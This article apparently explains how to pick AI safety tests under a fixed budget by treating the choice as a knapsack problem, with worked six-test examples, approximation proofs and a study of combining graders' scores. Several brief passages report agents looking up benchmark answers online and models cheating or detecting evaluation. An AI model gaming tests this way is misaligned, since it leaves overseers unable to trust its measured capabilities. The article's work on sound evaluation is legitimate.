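# Choosing AI safety tests under a fixed budget: knapsack selection from noisy grader scores

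## The problem: more safety tests than the budget can pay for

AI safety testing means running an AI model under controlled conditions to find out whether it can do something dangerous or tends to behave in ways its developer would not accept. Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also test them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A *test* is one evaluation that a team can buy and run on a model, such as a set of questions or computer tasks. A *dangerous-capability test* checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A *trial* is one run of the model on one task within a test.

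Teams don't have enough money, computing power and staff to run every candidate test, so they have to choose. This choice can be treated as a *knapsack problem*, a standard model from operations research in which items with given costs and values are picked to maximize total value within a budget. If several people or AI models have scored how useful each candidate test would be, a team could use those scores as the values. Applying this approach to dangerous-capability tests is a proposal that combines established methods.

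### A deadline and a list

Suppose a small team gets access to a new model two weeks before its release. Some outside testers get less time than that. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they now get days where they used to get weeks, and they often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers.

The list of things to check is long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released that July, has sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), accidental destruction of users' data, and biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. It also has sections on the model's ability to speed up AI research and on whether the model deliberately underperforms during testing. Several of these sections contain more than one test.

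A single test can use up the whole two weeks. METR's best-known test estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team launches six trials on each task, about 1,000 in all, which in theory takes a day. In practice, the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people check the trials in which the model may have cheated. METR skips some models for lack of capacity.

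METR (2024) designed an earlier protocol for testing whether models can act autonomously so that a small team could run it in about a month with a few million dollars. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that thorough, timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

### What each kind of test consumes

Question sets are usually the cheapest tests. The team sends the model a fixed list of questions and compares its replies with an answer key, so most of the cost is the model's output. But their coverage is incomplete. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that current biology question sets cover factual knowledge and short digital tasks but miss the manual skill that laboratory work needs.

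In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps, for instance to repair a piece of software. The cost depends on the model, the *scaffold* (the program that gives the model its tools and manages the loop) and how many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) the evaluator lets the model use. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At the September 2025 prices listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a hundred million tokens cost $1,500 to $7,500 on Claude Opus 4.1 and $10 to $40 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes.

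The best public list of test prices is in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 Hugging Face article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes sharing evaluation data. Each price covers running one model or agent through the whole test once. The prices are for general capability benchmarks, but dangerous-capability tests built the same way use the same resources.

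| Test | What the model does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | programs scientific algorithms, 338 sub-problems | $0.12 – $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixes 50 reported software bugs | $4 – $1,600 |
| GAIA | answers questions by web search and reasoning | $7.80 – $2,829 |
| HELM (2022) | goes through 42 language scenarios | $85 – $10,926 |
| MLE-Bench | enters 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
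| PaperBench | replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Prices vary widely within rows as well as between them, and a higher price does not reliably buy a better measurement. Hugging Face notes that on one web-navigation benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Grading can also be a large part of the price. A *grader of answers* is a person or model that scores what the tested model did in a trial. PaperBench uses a model for this, and with a small one, grading accounts for about $1,320 of the total. With the larger model o1, grading would cost about $16,600, twice the cost of the trials themselves.

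Whole testing programmes cost more. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 trials across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than two dollars each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a later total of about $46,000 for 242 passes of an agent through a benchmark, or about $190 each. Both totals cover only one attempt at each combination. Making eight attempts, the number Hugging Face treats as statistically credible, would raise the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' trials to about $320,000.

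These costs exclude staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before their shared software existed. At an assumed $150 an hour, a forty-hour week of an engineer's time costs $6,000, more than twice as much as the most expensive GAIA pass in the table.

Tests of refusals and safeguards range from very cheap to very expensive. A simple test counts how many harmful requests on a list the model refuses, while a serious one has people or programs keep searching for a jailbreak. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours (in units of Nvidia's A100 chip) on automated searches for GPT-5.6, which would be over $700,000 at even a dollar an hour. It also used human experts, and expert searches can now take much longer. AISI found that the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.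 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000. A team planning such a search cannot know its price in advance, because the price depends on how good the safeguards are.

The cost of having experts read transcripts usually adds to the cost of another test. METR's 2024 protocol asked that someone read every trial in which the model fell short of full marks, to check that the equipment hadn't caused the failure. If 500 of 1,000 trials fall short and each takes ten minutes to read, the reading takes 83 hours and costs about $12,500 if the reader's time also costs $150 an hour. Cutting this reading first would be a mistake. When Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help review their logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online. They also found a leak of test data in one scaffold, which invalidated its results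 after the team had already paid for the trials.

Trials with human participants take far more time and money than other safety tests. Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work behind making a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them leading models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants could work in a biosafety laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attended 37 on average, so the study used about 22,600 hours of paid participant time, in addition to the laboratory, reagents and staff. A trial that takes eight weeks can't fit into a two-week window, whatever the budget.

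Test materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test built on serious unpublished software flaws. One such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them would cost at least $500,000 before the first trial.

### Two kinds of noise

The *worth* of a test is how much running it is expected to improve the decision it informs. A team can't look this up, so it asks *graders of tests*, people or models that score how much each candidate is worth running. Both the graders' scores and the test results contain errors, and the two kinds of error are easy to confuse because both look like uncertainty about a test.

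Each test *i* has a true worth *wᵢ*, and grader *j* gives it a score *sᵢⱼ = wᵢ + eᵢⱼ*, where *eᵢⱼ* is the grader's error. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging the scores of *m* graders divides the error variance by *m*. Averaging does not remove an error that all the graders share.

The noise in a test's result arises after the team has bought the test. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Running eight times as many trials therefore multiplies the price by eight but reduces the standard error by a factor of only about 2.8. The extra trials also reduce only the uncertainty from variation between attempts at the same task. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third,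 always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Repetition helps with the last group. For the others, the result depends on which tasks the test includes. The resulting uncertainty can be very wide. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Graders also introduce errors. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks on the original version of one customer-service benchmark. Repeating that test eight times would have made the score more precise without correcting the error.

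The biology study by Hong and colleagues shows both error in judging a test's worth and noise in its result. Before it began, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with AI would complete the core sequence of tasks. The researchers had assumed 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given the study a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people per group. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the study had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Anyone who had graded it beforehand using the forecasts would have overrated it, and a larger panel would not have helped much, since the researchers' own assumptions were even more optimistic. The result was also noisy. With five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group, the 95% interval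 for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI help being a serious hindrance or a large advantage.

Noise in a test's results is one of the things that lower the test's worth, *wᵢ*, so a good grader takes it into account. Grader error is a mistake in estimating *wᵢ*. More trials reduce the noise in the results, and more or better graders may reduce grader error, so a team that confuses the two will spend money on the wrong remedy.

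### The knapsack problem and what it assumes

Let there be *n* candidate tests. Test *i* costs *cᵢ* and is worth *wᵢ*, and the budget is *B*. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the team runs test *i* and 0 if it does not. The knapsack problem is to choose the *x*'s so as to

maximise *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

subject to *c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B*.

In practice, a team replaces each *wᵢ* with an estimate based on the graders' scores. It may also need separate budgets for dollars, computing time and staff hours, because it can't always hire another virologist two weeks before a release, even if it has the money. With 30 candidate tests there are more than a billion possible sets, but long-established methods can find the best one quickly at this size.

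*Efficient time-aware prioritization with knapsack solvers* (Alspaugh, Walcott and colleagues, 2007) applied knapsack selection to ordinary software, choosing and ordering the tests a program must pass when there is limited time to run them. No AI laboratory, government institute or auditor appears to have published a knapsack rule, or a similar one, for choosing which safety tests to run. The closest work addresses related problems. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a knapsack method that picks general benchmarks by cost and by how well they predict the rest. AISI's optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), determines when to stop sampling within a test that the evaluator has already chosen. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* advises evaluators to start from what they can evaluate efficiently and what fits the decision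 at hand, but it gives no formula for doing so.

The formula rests on four assumptions, and all of them are doubtful for safety tests.

Knapsack selection assumes that the cost of each test is known. But the evaluator partly decides what an agent test costs by choosing how many tokens to allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one of its cyber suites were solved only with ten million tokens or more, so a cheaper run with a lower token limit would not measure the same capability. Prices also change over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score falls five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the newest models rises three- to eighteenfold, so last year's costs are a poor guide to the cost of testing this year's model. AISI's work on how much to spend on each test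 bears most directly on this assumption.

The knapsack problem also assumes that each test's worth is known, but the team has only noisy scores. The top-ranked tests will tend to be those that graders overrated, a *selection bias* that statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Four of the later cases concern where the scores come from and how far to trust them: a comparison of twelve ways to combine graders' scores for thirty projects, the record of real grant panels, three cyber tests under the EU's proportionality principle, and the choice between cheap AI graders and expensive human ones.

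The third assumption, *additive worth*, is that a set of tests is worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Two question sets on virology may give the evaluator nearly the same information, so the second adds little. Two items can also be worth more together than separately. For example, reading transcripts is worth nothing unless the team also runs the trials that produce them. In software testing, Alspaugh and colleagues found that ignoring overlap made the selection only slightly to moderately less effective, and that the most sophisticated knapsack solvers did not always give the best selection. Whether ignoring overlap does as little harm with AI tests depends on how much they overlap, which is the subject of the case built on eleven tables of benchmark scores.

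Finally, the formula assumes that choosing a test doesn't change its value, but a developer who learns which tests an evaluator favours can train for them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models also increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. A case with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models examines how this affects a selection made in advance.

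## A six-test example solved as a knapsack

This example is invented, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. A team has $55,000 to spend on testing a model and six candidate tests to choose from. Several graders have scored the tests, and the team has combined their scores into one number for each test's worth. The comparison of twelve methods on thirty projects covers this step. The deadline is a few months away, so there is time even for a trial with human participants.

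| Test | Cost ($1,000s) | Worth | Worth per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: question set | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| B: safeguard test | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| C: cyber agent tasks | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| D: autonomy agent tasks | 25 | 35 | 1.4 |
| E: transcript study | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| F: human trial | 50 | 55 | 1.1 |

The unit of worth is arbitrary, but running a test worth 30 should improve the team's decision three times as much as a test worth 10. In E, experts read transcripts that the developer supplies, so the team can run E without C or D. The calculations treat the worths as correct and additive, so B and C together are worth 18 + 30 = 48. Greedy selection works differently when tests overlap, as shown in the case on eleven tables of benchmark scores.

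Running all six tests would cost $125,000. There are 64 possible sets, counting the empty one, and 29 of them fit the budget. That is few enough to list by hand, but doing so becomes impractical at about ten tests.

### Choosing by worth per dollar

The obvious method is *greedy selection*. The team ranks the tests by worth per dollar and goes down the list, adding each one that still fits. It buys A, B and C for $35,000. D would bring the total to $60,000, so the team skips it and adds E. Adding F would then go far over budget. The greedy set A, B, C, E costs $50,000 and is worth 76.

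The best affordable set is B, C and D, which uses the full $55,000 budget and is worth 83. It leaves out A, the test with the highest worth per dollar. It replaces the greedy set's A and E (worth 28 for $20,000) with D (worth 35 for $25,000). Both options are worth 1.4 per $1,000, so the entire gain of 7 comes from spending the $5,000 that the greedy set leaves unspent.

Dantzig (1957) discussed the knapsack problem in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, a review of what linear programming could do for problems with all-or-nothing choices. Linear programming maximizes a weighted sum under fixed limits when quantities can be fractional. Bellman (1957) noted in the same journal later that year that Dantzig gave two approximate methods based on linear programming and an exact one based on dynamic programming.

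Suppose the team could buy 80% of a test for 80% of its price and get 80% of its worth. Greedy selection would then always give the best result. The team would buy A, B and C whole and spend the remaining $20,000 on 80% of D, for a total of 10 + 18 + 30 + 28 = 86. No other plan can beat this, because the money goes first to the tests with the most worth per dollar, so moving any of it elsewhere could not raise the total.

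The 86 is also an upper bound for the original problem, because every set of whole tests is still available when the team may also buy fractions of tests. A team that has done only the greedy calculation therefore knows that its 76 is at least 76/86, or 88%, of the best possible worth. The true share is 76/83, or 92%.

### Finding the best set with a table

Dynamic programming finds the best set exactly by solving smaller versions of the problem and reusing the answers. Let *V*(*i*, *b*) be the highest worth the team can get from the first *i* tests with a budget of *b*. There are two possibilities for test *i*. If the team leaves it out, the best it can do is *V*(*i* − 1, *b*). If the team buys it, it gains *wᵢ* and has *b* − *cᵢ* left for the earlier tests. So

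*V*(*i*, *b*) = max{ *V*(*i* − 1, *b*), *wᵢ* + *V*(*i* − 1, *b* − *cᵢ*) },

where *V*(0, *b*) = 0 and the second option exists only if *cᵢ* ≤ *b*.

All the costs in the example are multiples of $5,000, so the table needs only twelve columns, for budgets of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 55. Seven of them are enough to follow the calculation:

| Tests considered | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
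| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A–B | 0 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| A–C | 0 | 10 | 18 | 48 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| A–D | 0 | 10 | 18 | 48 | 63 | 75 | 83 |
| A–E | 0 | 10 | 18 | 48 | 63 | 76 | 83 |
| A–F | 0 | 10 | 18 | 48 | 63 | 76 | 83 |

The cell for tests A–D and a budget of 55 is 83, the larger of two totals. Leaving out D gives 58, the value in the row above. Including D gives 83, which is D's 35 plus 48, the best total from A–C with the remaining budget of 30.

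The team recovers the set by working backwards from the bottom right corner. Adding E and F doesn't change the 83, so the team can leave both out. Adding D does change it, so D is in the set and the remaining budget falls to 30. In the 30 column, adding C raises the figure from 28 to 48, so C is in, which leaves 10. In the 10 column, adding B raises the figure from 10 to 18 and uses up the money, so the set is B, C and D.

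The bottom row also gives the best worth for every smaller budget, and tests can drop out of the best set as the budget grows. With $40,000, the best set is A, B, D. With $45,000 it is B, C, E, and with $50,000 it is A, B, C, E, the greedy set. D returns at $55,000. A team whose budget changes after planning should therefore solve the problem again, because adding or removing one test may not give the best set. The same calculation can support a request for more money. With $60,000, the team could buy A, B, C and D, worth 93, which is 10 more than the best set at $55,000.

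A small cost overrun can also change the exact answer. The set B, C, D uses the whole budget, so if D costs $26,000, 4% more than estimated, the set no longer fits and the greedy set becomes the best one. Agent tests are especially prone to such overruns because their costs are hard to predict. A cautious team could enter a high estimate for such a test or hold back part of the budget.

With six tests, the full table has 72 cells, so filling it in takes no less work than listing the 64 sets. The table saves work when there are more tests. For 30 tests and a budget of $500,000 counted in steps of $1,000, it has about 15,000 cells, compared with about a billion possible sets.

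### How greedy selection can fail, and a simple repair

Greedy selection reached 92% of the best worth in the example, but it can do far worse. Suppose the budget is still 55 and there are only two candidate tests, one costing 1 and worth 2, and the other costing 55 and worth 55. The small test has twice the worth per dollar, so the team buys it first. It then has 54 left, can't afford the other test, and ends up with a worth of 2 instead of 55.

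The result gets worse as the numbers grow. If the large test's cost, its worth and the budget are all 1,000, the team gets a worth of 2 out of a possible 1,000. Greedy selection on its own therefore has no *approximation guarantee*, which is a proven minimum share of the best possible worth that a method always reaches. This could plausibly happen in safety testing, where a cheap question set may compete with a human trial that would take the entire budget.

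An easy repair is to compare the greedy set with the single most valuable test that fits the budget, and take whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best possible set.

The proof uses the fractional bound. We discard any test that costs more than the whole budget, since no affordable set can contain it. We number the remaining tests by worth per dollar, highest first, and let test *k* be the first one that doesn't fit when the team adds them in order. If they all fit, the greedy set contains every remaining test and is the best set. Let *G* be the worth of the greedy set, *M* the worth of the best single test, and OPT the worth of the best affordable set.

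If the team could buy fractions, its best plan would be tests 1 to *k* − 1 and part of test *k*. OPT can't exceed the worth of that plan, and the plan is worth no more than it would be with the whole of test *k*. So

OPT ≤ (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*₋₁) + *wₖ*.

The greedy set contains all the tests before *k*, so the part in brackets is at most *G*. Test *k* fits the budget on its own, so *wₖ* is at most *M*. Therefore OPT ≤ *G* + *M*, and the larger of *G* and *M* is at least OPT/2.

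In the six-test example, *k* is D and the inequality is 83 ≤ 58 + 35. The best single test is F, worth 55, so the team keeps the greedy set. In the two-test example, the repair makes the team switch to the large test, which is the best choice.

This rule can't guarantee more than half of the best possible total. For example, a budget of 100 might be available for three tests, one costing 1 and worth 2, and two costing 50 and worth 50 each. Greedy selection picks the small test first and then has room for only one large test, for a total of 52. The best set is the two large tests, worth 100. Scaling up the budget and the costs and values of the large tests together brings the rule's share of the best total as close to one half as we like.

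*Approximate algorithms for the 0/1 knapsack problem* (Sahni, 1975) gives a series of increasingly accurate methods. The team chooses a small number *k*, takes every set of up to *k* tests that fits the budget as a starting set, fills up each one greedily, and keeps the best result. This guarantees at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the best possible worth, which is half when starting from single tests and three-quarters when starting from sets of up to three.

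In the example, starting from D leads the team to A, B, D, E, worth 81. Starting from pairs does no better, because if the team starts with any two tests from the best set, greedy selection adds A next and leaves no room in the budget for the third. Starting from sets of three finds the best set, because B, C, D is one of the starting sets. With 30 tests and *k* = 3, there are at most 4,526 starting sets, which a computer can check quickly. But the number of starting sets grows roughly as the number of tests to the power *k*, and a guarantee of 99% would need *k* = 99.

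### Rounding the worths

Ibarra and Kim (1975), in *Fast approximation algorithms for the knapsack and sum of subset problems*, found a way to get as close to the best worth as one likes without that rapid growth. Their method rounds the worths coarsely enough to make the table small while limiting the total rounding error. A simple textbook version follows.

The team picks a tolerance *ε*, the share of the best worth it is willing to lose. With *n* tests, each affordable on its own, and a highest single worth of *w*_max, it sets the rounding unit to

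*K* = *ε* · *w*_max / *n*.

It then divides each worth by *K* and rounds down. In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 gives *K* = 0.5 × 55/6, or about 4.58. A's worth of 10 becomes 2, B's becomes 3, C's 6, D's 7, E's 3 and F's 12. The team solves the problem exactly with these rounded worths and the original costs. The set {B, C, D} scores 3 + 6 + 7 = 16, and the next-best sets, {A, C, D} and {A, B, D, E}, both score 15. The team therefore still chooses the best set, although the tolerance allows it to lose half the worth.

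The guarantee follows from adding up the rounding errors. Rounding down reduces each test's worth by less than *K*, so it reduces the total worth of any set by less than *nK*. Let *S* be the set that fits the budget and has the highest rounded score. Its worth before rounding is at least *K* times its rounded score. This is at least *K* times the rounded score of the optimal set, which is at least OPT − *nK*. We chose *K* so that *nK* equals *ε* · *w*_max. The most valuable single test fits the budget on its own, so *w*_max is at most OPT, and *S* is worth at least (1 − *ε*) · OPT.

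At a tolerance of 0.5, the loss in the example can't exceed 27.5, so the team is sure of a value of at least 55.5. A tolerance of 1 guarantees nothing. The unit is then about 9.17, and the team might pick any of three sets that tie with a score of 7: B, C, D, worth 83; A, C, D, worth 75; and A, F, worth 65.

To benefit from the smaller worths, the team has to change the table's columns to stand for total rounded worth. Each cell then holds the lowest cost of reaching that total with the tests considered so far, and the answer is the highest total whose lowest cost fits the budget. No rounded worth exceeds *n*/*ε*, so the total is at most *n*²/*ε*, and a table with *n* rows has about *n*³/*ε* cells. For 30 tests and a tolerance of 5%, that is 540,000 cells, regardless of the size of the budget or the number of digits in the costs.

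Computer scientists call this a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*. It comes within any chosen fraction of the optimum, and its running time grows only as a power of the number of tests and of 1/*ε*. *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists fifty years of faster versions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the running time of Ibarra and Kim's scheme grows as *n* + (1/*ε*)⁴. By 2025 the exponent on 1/*ε* was down to 2, and Chen and colleagues have lowered it to 1.981. At a tolerance of 1%, lowering the exponent from 4 to 2 cuts the second term from 100 million to 10,000, and lowering it to 1.981 cuts the term to about 9,200. With thirty candidate tests, none of these improvements would be noticeable.

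A testing team is unlikely to need the rounding scheme, since the exact table is small enough to compute. But the proof also shows how to bound the error from scoring tests on a coarse scale. If graders use a ten-point scale, and each score is within half a point of what they would have given on a finer one, then the total for any set of the six tests is off by at most three points. That's a modest loss if the best set has a total in the forties. A finer scale would not remove the graders' mistakes about what the tests are worth.

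### When staff run out before money

Suppose A takes 1 staff week, B takes 2, C takes 3, D takes 5, E takes 6 and F takes 12, and the team has 9 staff weeks. The set B, C, D needs 10 weeks and the greedy set needs 12, so neither is possible any longer. The best set is now A, C, D, which costs $50,000, takes all 9 weeks and is worth 75.

The team has $5,000 left that it can't usefully spend. Even an unlimited budget wouldn't help, because A, C, D is the best set that 9 staff weeks allow at any price. One more staff week would make B, C, D feasible again and add 8 to the total. A team that tracked only dollars would look for more funding instead of an engineer who is free for a week.

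The exact method carries over with one more dimension. If test *i* takes *tᵢ* staff weeks, the recurrence becomes

*V*(*i*, *b*, *t*) = max{ *V*(*i* − 1, *b*, *t*), *wᵢ* + *V*(*i* − 1, *b* − *cᵢ*, *t* − *tᵢ*) },

where the second option exists only if the test fits both budgets. The example needs 6 × 12 × 10 = 720 cells. Thirty tests, 500 steps of money and 50 staff weeks need about 750,000. A third budget for computing time, in 100 steps, would bring this to 75 million, which an ordinary laptop can still handle. Each further budget multiplies the table again, so a team with five or six separate limits would do better with a general integer-programming solver, software that searches for the best all-or-nothing choice under any number of linear limits.

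Adding a second budget harms the guarantees more than the exact method. Greedy selection no longer has an obvious ranking to use. In the example, ranking the tests by worth per dollar selects A, B and C, and so does ranking them by worth per staff week. That set is worth 58, or 77% as much as the best set.

Taking the better of the greedy set and the best single test no longer guarantees half the optimum either. Suppose one test costs 1, takes all 9 available staff weeks and is worth 2, while nine other tests each cost 6, take one week and are worth 6. A team ranking by worth per dollar buys the first test and has no staff left. The best single test is worth 6. The other nine together would cost 54, take 9 weeks and be worth 54, so the rule reaches only a ninth of the optimum. With more and smaller tests, the share can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

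Linear programming gives a weaker guarantee. As before, the team first discards any test that doesn't fit the budgets by itself, which here rules out F. When the team can buy fractions of tests under two budgets, there is always a best plan with at most two partial tests. The best set of whole tests can't be worth more than the whole tests in that plan plus the two partial ones at full worth. So the most valuable of three options (the plan's whole tests together, or either partial test alone) is worth at least a third of the optimum. In the example, the best fractional plan is A, B and C with 60% of D. It gives an upper bound of 79, while the best set of whole tests is worth 75.

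The rounding scheme breaks down with two budgets because each cell in its table holds the lowest cost of reaching a given worth. A lowest cost always exists with one budget, but with two, one set of tests may need fewer dollars and another fewer staff weeks, so the team can't discard either. Theorists have proved that no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for two budgets unless P = NP.

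Slower schemes with a guarantee exist for any fixed number of budgets, and *Approximation algorithms for the m-dimensional 0-1 knapsack problem* (1984) analyses how such methods behave in the worst case and on random problems. One approach is to try every small starting set, fill the remaining budgets allowing fractions of tests, and then drop the partial tests. With two budgets and a tolerance of 10%, the starting sets need up to about 20 tests. On a list of 30, that covers nearly all of the billion possible sets, so the team might as well check every one. For a problem of this size, the exact table is faster and more accurate than this scheme.

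### Why computational hardness hardly matters here

The knapsack problem is *NP-hard*. It is easy to check whether a given set of tests fits the budget and is worth at least a given amount, by adding up the costs and the values. But nobody knows a method that always finds such a set, if there is one, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits needed to write the problem down. If such a method existed, there would be one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether that is possible is the P versus NP question.

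The dynamic-programming table is not such a method, because its size is the number of tests times the number of budget steps. Adding one digit to every cost and to the budget makes the problem only slightly longer to write down, but it makes the table ten times as wide. The hard cases for this method are therefore ones with very long numbers. For 30 tests and a budget of $500,000, counting in thousands of dollars takes 15,000 cells. Counting in cents would take 1.5 billion cells, which is slow but possible. It would also be pointless, because nobody can predict the cost of an agent test to the cent.

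Even with very long numbers, 30 tests are manageable. The team can split them into two groups of 15 and list all 32,768 possible sets of tests from each group. After sorting one list by cost, it can quickly find the best set there that fits in the budget remaining after each set in the other list. The best of these pairs is the answer. With 40 tests, each list has about a million sets.

Another exact method, *branch and bound*, uses the fractional bound to skip most of the search. In the original example with one budget, the team starts with its greedy set, worth 76. Buying F leaves $5,000 for other tests, and any set that includes F is worth at most 65, so the team rules out all of those sets. Without D and F, the best set is A, B, C and E, which the team already has. Any better set must therefore include D and exclude F, which leaves 16 sets out of 64. A few more steps lead to the best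 set, B, C and D. In 1967 a branch-and-bound program solved 50-item problems in about four seconds each on an IBM 7094 mainframe.

Computer scientists have also tried to establish how much time NP-hard problems need. Some of the finer hardness results rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, or on its strong form. Those results lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, though P versus NP is still open. "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), covers the result.

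A different conjecture implied that no exact method could be substantially faster than the table when the number of tests grows in proportion to the budget. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) also refuted that conjecture, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) then gave an exact method whose running time depends on the largest single cost raised to the power 1.961. The best earlier methods needed roughly the square of that cost.

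These results change the theory of the problem, but they don't help a testing team choose tests faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants hidden in their running times as enormous. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. A spreadsheet or a short program based on the 1957 method will find the best set from a few dozen tests.

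Errors in the worths limit the result much sooner than computation does. In the one-budget example, B, C, D beats A, B, D, E by only 83 to 81. If the graders put C at 30 but it is really worth 27, A, B, D, E is better, and no algorithm can detect this from the scores. The team loses only 1, since B, C, D is still worth 80. Larger errors lead to larger losses. If C is worth 27 and the graders also overrated D, which is really worth 20, the exact method's choice of B, C, D is worth 65, while the greedy set is worth 73.

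## Thirty projects and twelve ways to combine graders' scores

The six-test example gave each test a single value. A real team would have several graders who score the same test differently, so it would need a rule for combining their scores before choosing tests. Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2024), in *A knapsack for collective decision-making*, compared twelve such rules in a simulation. They set the true values of the projects, so they could measure how much value each rule lost.

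The paper studies public projects, such as wind farms and other climate measures, graded by groups of people with a stake in the outcome. For its results to carry over to safety tests, each test must have a single true worth that all the graders are trying to estimate. The graders must report their honest opinions, and their errors must be independent and average out to zero, which rules out shared errors. As in any knapsack problem, the worth of a set of tests must be the sum of their individual worths, and the team must know what each test costs. Graders must also be more accurate about tests in their own field, which is the most plausible of these conditions, since a virologist probably judges a biology test better than a cyber test.

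### Errors that grow with distance from the grader's field

Ge and colleagues place projects and graders on a line from 0 to 10 that stands for subject matter. Project *i* has position *pᵢ* and grader *j* has position *gⱼ*. As before, each score is the true value plus an error *eᵢⱼ*. Here the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

*σᵢⱼ* = |*pᵢ* − *gⱼ*|.

A grader at 5 makes no errors when scoring a project that is also at 5. For a project at 9, the same grader's errors have a standard deviation of 4, so about a third of the scores would be off by more than 4.

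Projects fall at random between 0 and 10. The graders are evenly spaced around 5, and the *spread* β is the distance from 5 to the outermost grader. When β is zero, all the graders have the same background. When it is more than 5, the outermost graders are outside the projects' range and don't match any project well.

This model overstates experts' accuracy because it assumes that a perfectly matched grader makes no error. No virologist knows exactly how much a biology test will improve a release decision, so rules that rely on expertise would probably have a smaller advantage in practice.

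### Choosing between two projects

Suppose two projects cost the same and the budget pays for only one. Their values are *a* and *b*, with *b* larger. The team combines the graders' scores into one number per project, and the errors in those two numbers are normal, with standard deviations *g*₁ and *g*₂. The second number minus the first then has mean *b* − *a* and standard deviation √(*g*₁² + *g*₂²). The team chooses the better project whenever this difference is positive, so the expected value of its choice is

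*V* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) · Φ( (*b* − *a*) / √(*g*₁² + *g*₂²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose two projects are worth 1 and 2 and sit at positions 3 and 8. A grader at position 5 scores them with errors that have standard deviations of 2 and 3, so it picks the better project with probability Φ(1/√13), or 61%. Averaging the scores of three such graders divides the standard deviations by √3 and raises the probability to 68%.

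Ge and colleagues averaged the formula over all possible positions. Tossing a coin would give an expected value of 1.5, and a perfect choice would give 2. One central grader gives 1.626. Averaging graders with the same background gives 1.700 with three graders, 1.744 with five and 1.776 with seven. Going from one grader to seven therefore raises the chance of a correct choice from 63% to 78%, and each extra pair adds less than the pair before.

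The plain mean is less accurate when graders have different backgrounds, because it gives full weight to graders who are far from the project. With three graders, the mean's error variance, averaged over all project positions, is 2.8 + 0.22β². A single central grader has an average variance of 8.3, so by this measure the mean is no better than that grader once β reaches 5.

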